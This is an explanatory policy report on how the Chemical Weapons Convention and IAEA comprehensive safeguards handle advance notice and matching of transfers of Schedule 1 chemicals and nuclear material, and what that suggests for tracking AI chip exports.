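# Advance notice of transfers of controlled chemicals and nuclear material as a model for AI chips

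## What a transfer notification does

A transfer notification is a message telling an authority that a specified item is moving, or has moved, to a new holder or place. For decades, governments have sent international organisations such notifications about nuclear material and the most dangerous chemicals. These organisations keep the records and can send inspectors. AI governance researchers have proposed similar notifications for the chips that train and run AI models.

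Suppose a company in the United States sells a rack of AI chips to a data center in Malaysia. The chips are accelerators, processors built for training or running AI models. Several of them sit together in a server, a computer with its own ordinary processors, memory and network connections, and a rack is a tall cabinet of servers wired together. This rack holds 72 accelerators, each with a serial number. Workers pack it into a crate, an airline carries it to Kuala Lumpur, and technicians switch it on a few weeks later. Some authority should presumably hear about this, but it is not obvious whether that should be the American government, the Malaysian government, an international body, or some combination of them. It is also unclear what the notification should contain, and whether it should arrive before workers close the crate, before the aircraft leaves, or after the rack is running.

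Treaties already set rules for transfers of sarin and enriched uranium. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons. Its member states report to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, receives the reports and carries out inspections. The Convention's strictest list, Schedule 1, includes sarin, ricin and saxitoxin. A state must normally give the Secretariat 30 days' notice before sending any of these chemicals abroad.

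For nuclear material, the counterpart is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). They keep accounts of the material, report them to the IAEA and let its inspectors check them. Each state's comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA sets out the detailed duties, including notice of shipments. These agreements follow a model text called INFCIRC/153 (an INFCIRC is an IAEA information circular).

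No international body receives notices about AI chips today. There are only national export controls, mainly American, and proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, makes comprehensive chip tracking one of its central obligations but acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement is missing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting smaller, with a registry among allied countries. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to the registry, from the factory until the chip is destroyed.

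### Notice, licence, consent and customs entry

Four kinds of paperwork could attach to the rack on its way to Malaysia, and they are easy to confuse.

Before a Schedule 1 chemical crosses a border, the sending and receiving governments must both notify the Technical Secretariat, but only to inform it. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contains no step at which the Secretariat approves or refuses the shipment. If the Secretariat does not reply, the chemical can leave once the notice period ends.

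A licence is government permission that an exporter must have before shipping. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries with a high risk of diversion. If the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States, the exporter can skip this licence by meeting certain reporting requirements.

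One shipment can need both a licence and a notice. Under the US nuclear rules in the eCFR's *Circumstances requiring advance notification*, a company that already holds an export licence for nuclear material must still give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission written notice before it ships more than a set amount to a state without nuclear weapons. The government requires both because it uses the licence to decide whether the material may be exported, possibly in several consignments, and the notice to learn the date and place of a particular consignment.

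Prior consent is a requirement that a government approve a transfer before it happens. The most familiar form is an export licence, which the exporter's own government grants. The more contentious form requires approval from a government that no longer has the item on its territory. For example, if the Malaysian data center later wanted to sell the rack to a buyer in Indonesia, it would need a US licence, because US law treats such a sale as a reexport and the November rule extends the licence requirement to reexports. The United States could therefore block the sale even though the rack belongs to a Malaysian company and is outside the United States. The CWC prohibits a state that receives a Schedule 1 chemical from passing it on to a third state, even with consent.

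The existing document most like an advance notice is the customs declaration, which describes goods at a border for purposes that include tariffs and trade statistics. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that a US exporter or its freight forwarder must file the shipment's details electronically before export and receives a transaction number as proof of filing. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can all read the filing, but the government does not publish it, for commercial and security reasons. A separate notice for chips may still be needed because the customs filing goes to the exporter's own government, so it does nothing to reassure a foreign government or an international inspectorate. Customs filings also don't cover transfers within a country, such as moving a rack from one Malaysian data center to another.

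### What authorities do with a notice

The most demanding use of a notice is to let an inspector check the item before it leaves. Under INFCIRC/153-type agreements, as the IAEA describes them, inspectors may identify nuclear material and, if possible, verify its quantity and composition before it goes abroad, and they have access to the location that the state has named in its notice. The American rule, copied in CustomsMobile's *Content of advance notification*, requires the company to state the weight, the chemical and physical form and the approximate number of items. The company must also give the estimated date and the place at which it will prepare the material for shipment, and where somebody can verify the quantity and composition. The time of packing matters more than the time of departure because an inspector who arrives after the container is shut has to open it again or take the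 contents on trust.

An inspector could read the rack's 72 serial numbers, switch on a sample of the machines to check that they work, and seal the crate. A criminal case suggests that switching on a sample is worthwhile. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already gone to China. An inspector who only read the stickers would pass these replicas. A check before departure would have shown that the genuine machines left the factory, but not where they were six months later.

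Checks of this kind can be done without a notification system. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter that wants case-by-case review of a licence for certain chips to China must have an independent American laboratory test a sample from each shipment before it leaves. The exporting country runs this check alone, as a condition of the licence. Inspectors who work for anyone other than the exporting country need notice, because they would otherwise not know that there was anything to inspect.

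A more routine use is to keep inventories current. The arithmetic is that of any stockroom:

stock now = opening count + receipts − shipments − losses

The IAEA takes its opening count of a state's nuclear material from an initial report, which the state must submit within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement enters into force. It then updates the count from later reports of changes that states must report, including imports and exports. This doesn't require advance notice, because the total is the same when states send their inventory change reports up to 30 days after the end of the month in which the change occurred.

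The United States lacks such a running balance for most chips abroad. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these add up past shipments and do not show what is on a site now. Suppose a data center has received 10,000 accelerators over three years, lawfully sold 2,000 and scrapped 500. The export records still show 10,000. An inspector who counts 7,500 cannot tell from those records whether the other 2,500 were lawfully sold, scrapped or smuggled. Companies that BIS has approved as Data Center Validated End Users are an exception, because they must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

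*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes closing the gap with a central registry of chips, their owners and their locations, which the parties would have to update at every sale. It rates such a registry as highly feasible and estimates that it would take less than a year. Counting the chips that already exist may be harder than recording sales. Transfer reports cover only changes, so a new system would miss every chip already in place until it next moved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that these older chips would still matter even if new ones soon far outnumbered them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

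Notices also allow matching, the comparison of two accounts of the same transfer. The CWC supports this by requiring both governments to notify the same transfer. Comprehensive safeguards agreements likewise provide for notice of transfers into and out of a state. If IAEA safeguards will not cover the material at its destination, the exporting state must arrange for the recipient to confirm the transfer to the IAEA.

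A mismatch is easy to interpret when the goods have serial numbers. If the American exporter reports 72 accelerators and the Malaysian data center reports 64, someone can list the eight missing serial numbers and ask about them. The absence of a Malaysian report is also informative. Nuclear accountants have a harder task because a receiver who weighs a drum of powder will rarely get exactly the shipper's figure. They record shipper/receiver differences on a separate line and have to judge whether a gap is larger than measurement error would explain.

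Matching the two reports is useful only to the extent that they are independent. If the data center's staff copy the exporter's packing list without opening the crate, the reports will agree whatever is inside. They will also agree if the two companies are colluding. Avellar and Grunewald make a similar point about shipping papers generally: people can forge them, and checking them works mainly against offenders of low to moderate sophistication. Having each government report separately makes lying harder, because the liar must deceive or recruit people on both sides.

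### Units, and how the goods differ

Officials in the three fields use different units. The CWC uses mass. A state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and a special rule on saxitoxin applies to quantities of 5 milligrams or less. The IAEA converts mass into effective kilograms, a unit that weights nuclear material by type and enrichment, so a kilogram of plutonium counts ten thousand times as much as a kilogram of natural uranium.

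A simple count of AI chips would treat old and new accelerators as equal, so US export controls use total processing performance (TPP). TPP measures a chip's peak computing speed, which is roughly the number of arithmetic operations it can carry out each second, weighted by the precision of the numbers involved. Officials can add up the TPP of all the chips in a rack or a building. Because TPP measures capacity, a chip has the same TPP whether it runs day and night or is still in its crate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, notes that a treaty could instead limit the total number of operations performed. Shipping notices can't show whether an owner is complying with such a limit, because compliance depends on how the owner uses the chips.

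Schedule 1 chemicals have very few lawful uses. The OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* mentions some cancer medicines, the testing of protective equipment and, for saxitoxin, the calibration of tests for shellfish poisoning. Relatively few industrial facilities handle any Schedule 1 chemicals. The Convention is less strict about chemicals with large civilian markets. Triethanolamine, a shampoo ingredient that can also be used to make a mustard agent, is on Schedule 3. Commercially, an AI accelerator is more like triethanolamine than sarin, so anyone designing a notification rule for chips should be cautious about copying the Schedule 1 rule unchanged.

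Nuclear material is hard to measure because much of it is in bulk form, as gas, liquid, powder or small pellets, and some of it changes into other elements inside a reactor. AI chips are easier to account for. Inspectors could identify them one by one, as they can the fuel assemblies that the IAEA classes as items, and the chips do not turn into anything else.

Accelerators are difficult to cover with transfer notifications because they are ordinary products sold in very large quantities, and a single chip can change hands several times before anyone uses it. According to Avellar and Grunewald, some customers buy directly from a chip designer such as Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and some through a few big distributors that supply a diffuse network of smaller resellers around the world. They judge that following the full paper trail of every chip through that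 network would not be feasible. A notification system would have to define which of these handovers count as transfers.

A transfer notification would also miss remote use of chips, because the customer logs in from abroad and the hardware stays where it is. Unlike a chemical such as ricin, accelerators can be used from another continent by customers who rent them over a network connection. BIS directed a large part of its November 2026 rule at this practice. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

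## How a Schedule 1 chemical transfer is notified

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for moving Schedule 1 chemicals between countries take up less than a page. They are in paragraphs 3 to 6 of Part VI of the Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces. Suppose a company in the United States plans to ship 100 milligrams of ricin on Thursday 15 April 2027 to a hospital laboratory in Singapore, which will use it in cancer research.

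### What the treaty requires of the two governments

Some transfers are illegal even with advance notice. A state may send a Schedule 1 chemical only to another member of the Convention, which had 193 members at the end of 2024 (OPCW, 2025). The chemical must be for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective (for example, testing gas masks) purposes, and the amount must be no larger than the purpose justifies. The one-tonne limit applies both to what a state acquires in a year and to what it holds, so Singapore must count the ricin towards both.

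The retransfer ban in paragraph 4 would forbid the hospital from passing leftover ricin to a colleague in Malaysia. The colleague would have to order from the American company, and the American and Malaysian governments would have to send new notices. As worded, the ban does not stop the hospital from returning the ricin to the United States, although the return would be a separate transfer and need its own notice. The ban makes record-keeping simple, because a chemical sent to another country can lawfully leave it only to return to the country it came from. It also rules out regional distributors who import in bulk and sell to neighbouring countries, which is a normal way to sell AI chips.

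Paragraph 5 requires 30 days' notice and sets no minimum quantity, so both governments must report even a 100-milligram transfer. It doesn't specify what the notice must contain, or whether the 30 days end when the shipment leaves or when it arrives. A government that gives notice 30 days before departure meets the deadline on either reading.

Each government must then make an annual declaration of the transfers that took place, within 90 days of the end of the year. The declaration gives the chemical's name, structural formula and registry number, and the quantity, recipient and purpose of each transfer. If the American company cancelled the shipment in April, the Secretariat would have two notices but no matching declarations, and it would have to find out why.

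### From the company to The Hague

Governments depend on companies to tell them about shipments, so national deadlines must be earlier than the treaty's. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* sets the deadline at 45 days before export or import. That leaves the government 15 days to process the company's notice before it must submit its own. Singapore Customs' *Advanced Notification on Transfer of Schedule 1 Chemicals* also sets a 45-day deadline and requires a second notice once the transfer is complete.

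According to an archived version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Requirements*, the American notice must include the chemical's identity, the quantity in grams, the planned date, the purpose, and the recipient's name and street address. The company can send the notice before or after it applies for an export licence, but must send it separately. BIS then replies with the earliest date on which the company may ship. Unlike the American notice for nuclear exports, this one does not have to include the place where the company will pack the chemical. Part VI does not provide for an inspector to examine the parcel before it leaves.

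For the ricin, the latest permissible dates would be as follows.

| Date | Who acts | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The American company and the Singapore hospital | Each notifies its own government, 45 days ahead |
| 1 to 16 March 2027 | Both governments | They check the notices; BIS gives the company its earliest shipping date |
| 16 March 2027 | Both governments | Each notifies the Technical Secretariat, 30 days ahead |
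| 15 April 2027 | The American company | It ships the ricin, provided it has its export licence |
| After arrival | The Singapore hospital | It tells its government that the transfer is complete |
| Early 2028 | The American company | It sends BIS its annual report of exports |
| 30 March 2028 | Both governments | Each declares its 2027 transfers to the OPCW |

The last declaration comes nearly thirteen months after the company's first notice. If the US government took until 20 March to notify the Secretariat, the company could not ship before 19 April. The treaty's 30-day notice period is effectively 45 days for the company. An exporter of AI chips would probably also face a longer wait than any international notice period specified, because its government would need time to handle the paperwork.

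### Saxitoxin and the cost of waiting

Soon after the Convention took effect in 1997, the 30-day rule held up transfers of saxitoxin, which laboratories sometimes needed within days. Saxitoxin is a nerve poison made by some kinds of plankton. Shellfish that eat the plankton accumulate the poison, and people who eat the shellfish can die of paralysis within hours. It is on Schedule 1 because of its military past. According to the OPCW's *Saxitoxin Fact Sheet* (2014), a US Army laboratory isolated it in the 1950s and investigated it as a weapon, and the army apparently loaded it into small darts. The United States proposed listing it in 1984. Some negotiators thought it belonged on the less strict Schedule 2, but in 1992 they agreed on Schedule 1.

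By 1998 more than 30 countries had programmes to test shellfish for this group of poisons. The only test that regulators accepted internationally was to inject shellfish extract into mice and estimate the amount of poison from their reaction. To calibrate it, laboratories needed saxitoxin solutions of known strength, which the US Food and Drug Administration and Canada's National Research Council supplied. One supplier shipped them in units of 360 micrograms.

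The OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) reports that under the notification rule, saxitoxin deliveries that had taken days could take six or eight weeks. The treaty requires 30 days' notice, and national paperwork presumably accounts for the rest. The delay was dangerous because nobody could predict when the plankton would bloom or how long the shellfish would stay poisonous, so a laboratory could not know a month ahead when it would need more saxitoxin. Laboratories could have kept larger stocks, but that would have meant storing more of a Schedule 1 poison in more places.

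The Secretariat held the seminar on 23 and 24 September 1998 to help the OPCW's Executive Council resolve the problem. Thirteen participants signed a statement that the 30-day period was putting lives at risk, and that transfers of less than 5 milligrams could meet urgent research and health needs. Twelve came from ten countries and the other from UNESCO's oceanographic commission. They signed as scientists, not on behalf of their governments. Jellett Biotek, a firm that presented a paper on diagnostic test kits at the seminar, had a commercial interest in easier supply. The suppliers of the calibration solutions had much less commercial interest because they charged no more than their costs.

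The member states changed the Annex about a year later. According to the OPCW, the change took effect on 31 October 1999, and a correction took effect the following March. The new paragraph, 5bis, lifts the 30-day wait for transfers of 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes. Governments must still notify the Secretariat by the time of the transfer.

The exception is narrower than the scientists had asked for, because it leaves out research, which their statement covered. It also left the retransfer ban in place. Some researchers needed saxitoxin labelled with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that makes the molecule easy to trace. The seminar's report records that supplies of this labelled toxin had stopped for every country that could not purify saxitoxin itself, and that some research, including work on antidotes, had halted. The retransfer ban may have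 been the reason. If a company bought toxin from one country and labelled it in another, it could no longer sell the result to a third, however short the notice period.

The 5-milligram limit is generous for a testing laboratory, which could receive 13 of the 360-microgram units in one shipment. But the fact sheet reports deaths in adults who had swallowed as little as 0.5 milligrams, a tenth of the limit. The exception is easier to defend on the grounds that weapons would take far more toxin than laboratories use. Saxitoxin is also very hard to obtain in bulk. In one experiment, researchers processed about eight tonnes of clams to get one gram.

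Laboratories may not have benefited as soon as the treaty changed, because many countries had written the 30-day rule into their own law. Finland timed its new law to take effect on the same day as paragraph 5bis and was the first state to report such a law to the Secretariat. Others were still amending theirs in January 2000, according to the OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000). A copy of the US export rule archived in 2009 still required 45 days' notice for any quantity of any Schedule 1 chemical, with no exception for saxitoxin. Current US regulations require three days' notice for these small medical shipments, and Singapore requires five.

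### How many notices arrive, and how many are missing

States transfer Schedule 1 chemicals so rarely that an official could read a year's notices in an afternoon. In their annual declarations, five states declared ten transfers for 2022 (OPCW, 2024), and 17 states declared 29 for 2023.

Even so, the two sides' records did not always match. Both governments notified and declared nine of the ten transfers in 2022 and 28 of the 29 in 2023. Only the receiving state notified and declared the other transfer each year, a total of 2 out of 39, or about 5 percent.

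In both cases the sender failed to report the transfer, but the receiver, which now holds the chemical, did report it to the Secretariat. A missing notice from the receiver would probably be more worrying, because a state that wanted to hide a stock of sarin would have good reason not to report its arrival. Clerical error is a plausible explanation for the two missing notices, but the figures can't confirm it. They also omit any transfer that neither government reported.

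Neither annual report records what the Secretariat did about the missing notices. For Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, where mismatches are far more common, the reports describe the Secretariat following up with the states concerned. It would presumably do the same for Schedule 1, by asking the government that gave no notice whether it had sent the chemical and, if so, why it had not reported the transfer.

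Late declarations slow this down. Until the slower government files, the Secretariat cannot tell whether its declaration is late or missing. In 2024, 76 of the 102 states that submitted annual declarations of past activities (about 75 percent) met the deadline, down from 80 percent of a smaller group the year before. These declarations cover all the schedules, so the share for Schedule 1 alone could differ.

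### What notice adds without a power to refuse

The notices are useful partly because the two national governments can block a shipment, although the Secretariat cannot, and the notice rule requires both governments to learn about it beforehand. American law makes the notice a condition of the trade, so a company has to explain itself to officials who can stop the shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on activities involving Schedule 1 chemicals* prohibits a company from importing a Schedule 1 chemical unless it has given notice, the chemical comes from a member state, and both the purpose and the quantity are permissible.

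The notice rule also lets an investigator establish a breach without proving intent. Suppose customs officers in Singapore open a parcel and find ricin that neither the sending nor the receiving government has notified. Without the rule, they would have to show that somebody meant to use the ricin for a forbidden purpose, which is difficult because a cancer researcher or a poisoner could use the same vial. Under paragraph 5, the missing notices are a breach whatever the ricin was for.

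For some recipients, the transfer paperwork may be the only information the Secretariat gets. Part VI provides for regular inspection of facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals, except laboratories that make very small amounts. States had declared 28 Schedule 1 facilities by the end of 2024, and inspectors visited 11 of them that year. The Singapore hospital makes no ricin, so it would not be one of these facilities or have to file a facility declaration under Part VI. The Secretariat would know about its 100 milligrams because two governments had reported them.

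If a notice looked suspicious, the Secretariat could ask questions during the 30 days. A member state could also request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a site in another member state. No state requested one in 2023 or 2024.

The 30-day wait is harder to explain. Part VI gives the Secretariat no specific task during that time, and most of the benefits above would remain if the notices arrived the day before shipment. The main exceptions are the chance to ask questions while the sender still has the chemical and the time for a government to change its mind. The member states decided that these two benefits did not justify delaying small medical shipments of saxitoxin, so they kept the notice for those shipments but removed the wait.

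## How an international nuclear shipment is notified under comprehensive safeguards

During the notice period for a nuclear shipment, inspectors can examine the material before the exporter packs it. The rules are in paragraphs 91 to 97 of the IAEA's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972).

Suppose a factory in South Korea sells 24 fuel assemblies to a nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates. A fuel assembly is a bundle of metal tubes filled with uranium pellets. These 24 hold 10 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Neither country has nuclear weapons, and each has a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The factory plans to pack the fuel on Monday 3 May 2027 and ship it two weeks later. If each government acts as late as the rules allow, the timetable is as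 follows.

| Date | Who acts | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2027 | South Korea | It notifies the IAEA of the export, two weeks before packing |
| 3 May 2027 | The factory | It packs the fuel, and IAEA inspectors may check and seal it |
| 17 May 2027 | The factory | It ships the fuel |
| 14 June 2027 | The Emirates | It takes responsibility for the fuel at the port and notifies the IAEA of the import |
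| 21 June 2027 | The power station | It unpacks the fuel, and inspectors may attend |
| 30 June 2027 | South Korea | It reports the export in its accounts for May |
| 30 July 2027 | The Emirates | It reports the import in its accounts for June |

### Why the deadline runs from packing

South Korea must notify the IAEA after the buyer and seller conclude their contract, and "normally at least two weeks" before anyone prepares the fuel for shipping. The IAEA and a state can agree on a different procedure. The duty covers shipments of more than one effective kilogram, and this one is 16 effective kilograms under the weighting formula. Sending the fuel in small lots would not avoid the duty, because shipments to the same country within three months count together.

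The notice must identify the fuel and, if possible, give its expected quantity and composition. It must name the destination country, the point at which that country will take responsibility, and the material balance area that the fuel is leaving. A material balance area is a site, or part of one, where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. South Korea can give approximate dates for the fuel's departure and arrival, but it must give the actual dates and locations for packing because inspectors would need to go there.

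A deadline counted from departure would be much less useful. If South Korea only had to give notice two weeks before the fuel left on 17 May, it could do so on the morning of 3 May, and the factory could close the containers that afternoon. Inspectors must give at least 24 hours' warning of this kind of visit, so they would arrive too late to see the fuel before it was packed. While the assemblies are still in the factory's store, an inspector can read the number on each one and check its enrichment with a radiation detector. After packing, the same check requires unpacking the assemblies, which takes labour and could damage them.

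Once the factory has packed the fuel, inspectors can seal the containers if the IAEA wants seals or South Korea asks for them. Seals make it difficult to interfere with a container without leaving traces, as Nardi explains in *Transferencias internacionales de materiales nucleares* (1986). An inspector in the Emirates could then examine the seals before deciding whether to measure the fuel again. The IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), although that total covers every use of seals, not only shipments.

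Under paragraph 93, nothing the IAEA does or plans in response to the notice may delay the transfer. If the inspectors do not arrive in time, the factory can pack the fuel on schedule, and the IAEA will have to check it in the Emirates instead. The notice therefore places little burden on the factory, provided that it knows its packing date two weeks ahead. A fuel factory presumably does, since it makes assemblies to order for a particular reactor. Laboratories that needed saxitoxin urgently could not plan that far ahead.

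A factory could still defeat the check by changing its plans, because paragraphs 91 to 97 contain no rule for an exporter that gives notice correctly and then packs a week early. South Korea and the IAEA would have to cover that case in their detailed arrangements.

### From one government to the other

The two governments choose the point at which responsibility for the fuel passes to the Emirates, in this example the port. It must pass no later than the fuel's arrival at the power station. One of them is therefore responsible at every stage of the voyage, and a country does not become responsible merely because the ship calls there on the way. After the handover, the IAEA ends safeguards on the fuel under its agreement with South Korea and applies them under its agreement with the Emirates.

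The Emirates must send its own notice as early as possible, and no later than the day it takes responsibility for the material. The notice gives the delivery address and the planned unpacking date, so that inspectors can be there when staff open the containers. South Korea's notice only had to name the destination country, so if that country had many reactors, the IAEA might not know which one to visit until it heard from the importer.

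The importer's deadline gives the IAEA less notice than the exporter's. If the Emirates gave notice at the last moment and the power station opened the containers the day after the handover, the inspectors would barely have time to give their 24 hours' warning. The IAEA would still have known for eight weeks that fuel was coming, because South Korea had reported it.

A government must send the IAEA a special report without delay if an unusual incident during the shipment leads it to believe that nuclear material has been or may have been lost. A significant delay counts as such an incident, but INFCIRC/153 does not define "significant", so governments could disagree about whether a week in port for engine repairs qualifies. A special report gives the IAEA grounds for a special inspection, which can go beyond routine inspections.

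There is some reason to worry about theft during transport in particular. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) puts the share of thefts that happened in transit at more than half since 1993 and nearly 70 percent in the past decade. But these figures include other radioactive material as well as nuclear material, so they are weak evidence about reactor fuel, which is hard to steal because each assembly weighs several hundred kilograms.

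### Recipients and materials outside the full procedure

The procedure changes if the fuel will not be under IAEA safeguards in the recipient country. Suppose the customer were a power station in the United States. The United States has nuclear weapons, and the IAEA applies safeguards at only a few eligible American facilities. Unless the IAEA had selected this power station, it would not inspect the fuel there and might receive no accounting report. South Korea would have to arrange for the United States to confirm the transfer to the IAEA within three months of accepting responsibility for the fuel.

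South Korea has this duty because its own safeguards agreement cannot bind the United States. In practice it would need to secure the promise before shipping, while it still has the fuel the buyer wants. The confirmation closes the entry in South Korea's accounts, since the IAEA learns from a second government that the fuel arrived. It gives no assurance about what happens to the fuel afterwards.

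Uranium ore concentrate that is not yet pure enough for fuel-making or enrichment falls under the lighter rules of paragraph 34. A state that exports it to a country without nuclear weapons must tell the IAEA the quantity, composition and destination, and a state that imports it must report the quantity and composition. Neither duty applies if the material is for non-nuclear purposes, such as making ceramics. Paragraph 34 sets no minimum quantity or deadline and does not require a packing date. The drafters evidently wanted to know where this material was going but did not think it worth sending inspectors to observe the packing.

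### How the transfer enters the accounts

In its advance notice, each government describes the transfer it expects. It later records the actual transfer in an inventory change report, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the transfer took place.

The reports list the fuel in batches. A batch is material that the operator treats as one unit in its accounts and describes with a single set of measurements. For each batch, the report gives an identifying name, the weight of uranium, the date, and where the batch was shipped from and to. In the model reporting format, *Subsidiary Arrangement*, an import has the code RF, for "receipt foreign", and the importer must also enter the shipper's corresponding details.

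The reporting cycle is slow. The fuel leaves on 17 May, and the Emirates can lawfully report its arrival as late as 30 July, 74 days later. For the last month of that period, the IAEA's database would contain an export with no matching import, even though everyone had met their deadlines. If somebody stole the fuel at sea, the loss would not show up in the monthly accounts for weeks, so the IAEA would have to learn of it from a special report or from inspectors who came for the unpacking.

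Governments also send a material balance report within 30 days of each physical stocktaking. It compares the fuel on site with the total in the books. Nardi notes that the imports and exports in this report must agree with the inventory change reports for the same period. Inspectors also compare the reports with the facility's records, including shipping invoices. Inventing an import would therefore require falsifying several documents.

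### Matching the two reports

The IAEA compares export and import reports, a process it calls transit matching. Exporting governments also depend on it. The United States has exported more than 380,000 tonnes of nuclear material to over 45 countries since the mid-1950s. *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics* (Dessaules, Meehan and colleagues, 2018) describes IAEA matching as central to confirming that such exports arrived.

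Nardi, who ran one of the IAEA's data-processing sections, described in 1986 how the agency matched export and import reports. Software searched for a report from the destination country confirming the arrival of each reported export. To keep false matches rare, it accepted a pair only if the two reports met strict criteria, including an identical batch name. Staff then tried to match the remaining reports by hand.

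| Year of shipment | Shipment records | Matched by software | Matched by hand | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 19,600 | 2,995 | 16,309 | 296 |
| 1983 | 20,116 | 2,824 | 17,116 | 176 |
| 1984 | 20,295 | 5,474 | 14,568 | 253 |
| 1985 | 20,670 | 5,416 | 13,390 | 1,864 |
| 1986, to the end of May | 3,533 | 720 | 943 | 1,870 |

Staff and software together had matched all but about 1.2 percent of the records for 1982 to 1984 (725 of 60,011). According to Nardi, the older unmatched records concerned amounts far below a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The much larger numbers of unmatched records for 1985 and 1986 mostly reflect reports that had not yet arrived, so the latest few months made the system look less effective than it was.

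One shipment can also have many records, because one ship can carry many batches. The 20,670 records for 1985 included only 479 physical shipments of fresh low-enriched uranium, totalling 1,805 tonnes.

By 2016 the IAEA was receiving reports of about 900,000 nuclear material transactions a year, about 500,000 of them domestic or foreign transfers. These figures come from *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016), which followed a meeting at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with officials from the IAEA, Euratom, Canada, Japan and the United States. Software could match about 95 percent of domestic transfers but only 25 percent of foreign ones. The foreign rate had hardly changed since 1985, when it was 26 percent.

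The IAEA could not replace this work with inspections. It carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, Xinhua reports, and they had to cover everything from reactors to waste stores. Inspectors can check many batches in one visit, but they cannot watch most transfers.

### Innocent causes of mismatches

Batch names cause much of the manual work. Suppose the South Korean factory calls its batch KF-27-04. The power station may never learn that name, or may prefer one that fits its own records. The software then finds two reports of 24 assemblies under different batch names and cannot pair them, although a person could in a minute.

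Wrong country codes are worse, particularly when the batch name also differs. In an example from Nardi, country A ships material to country B but enters the code for country X. B correctly reports a receipt from A under a new batch name. The software cannot pair the reports, and they stay unmatched until somebody finds the mistakes.

Receivers also split one shipment into several batches on arrival or combine several small shipments into one, and *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) allows for both. Splitting can create a false discrepancy through rounding. States report natural uranium in whole kilograms, and INFCIRC/153 requires them to add up the weights of the items in a batch before rounding. If a shipper treats ten drums of 100.4 kilograms each as one batch, it reports 1,004 kilograms. A receiver that makes each drum a separate batch reports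 ten lots of 100 kilograms, so 4 kilograms appear to be missing.

Dates differ because the exporter records the departure and the importer records the arrival. Ships also sometimes turn back, and one exercise at the Oak Ridge meeting concerned a state that had already reported an export when it learned that the ship had broken down and returned without delivering. Unless the state corrects its report, the IAEA will keep looking for an import that never took place.

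Some receivers report late or not at all. Gilligan and colleagues warn against leaving unmatched transfers open for "months, years, or even decades", and point out that older cases are harder to resolve. But they conclude that inaccurate reports delay matching more than late ones do. An earlier deadline would therefore help little if clerks still entered the wrong codes.

To follow up on open cases, the IAEA may send an importing state a quarterly list of shipments that other states say they sent to it. Twice a year, it sends each exporting state a statement of its unconfirmed shipments. If a case stays open, the IAEA can question the governments and send inspectors. Its staff cannot pursue every case equally, so by 1986 they had begun to handle tiny shipments, such as samples of a few milligrams, separately.

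### Copied figures and tolerances

Gilligan and colleagues recommend that the receiver first report the shipper's batch name and weights and file corrections afterwards. This makes the shipper's and receiver's reports much easier to match, but the reports are no longer independent. Independent evidence comes only later, when the receiver checks the fuel and reports any difference.

Under American rules, as published by FindLaw, a company that receives nuclear material from abroad must complete both the supplier's and the receiver's parts of the transaction form. This is convenient when the foreign supplier does not use American forms. But the form then contains only one company's account, so the foreign government's own report is needed to check it.

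An alternative is to let the software accept small differences. The prototype that Frazar and colleagues built at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory considers a pair of reports only if the batch name, the element and the material balance areas agree. It then calculates:

match score = 1 − mass penalty − date penalty − item-count penalty

A score of 1 is a complete match. The prototype ignores small differences in mass and initially allowed dates to differ by up to 60 days. A pair that scores too low counts as a partial match, and the analyst can see whether the mass, the date or the number of items lowered the score. An inspector can plan a better visit knowing that two items are missing than knowing only that the reports disagree.

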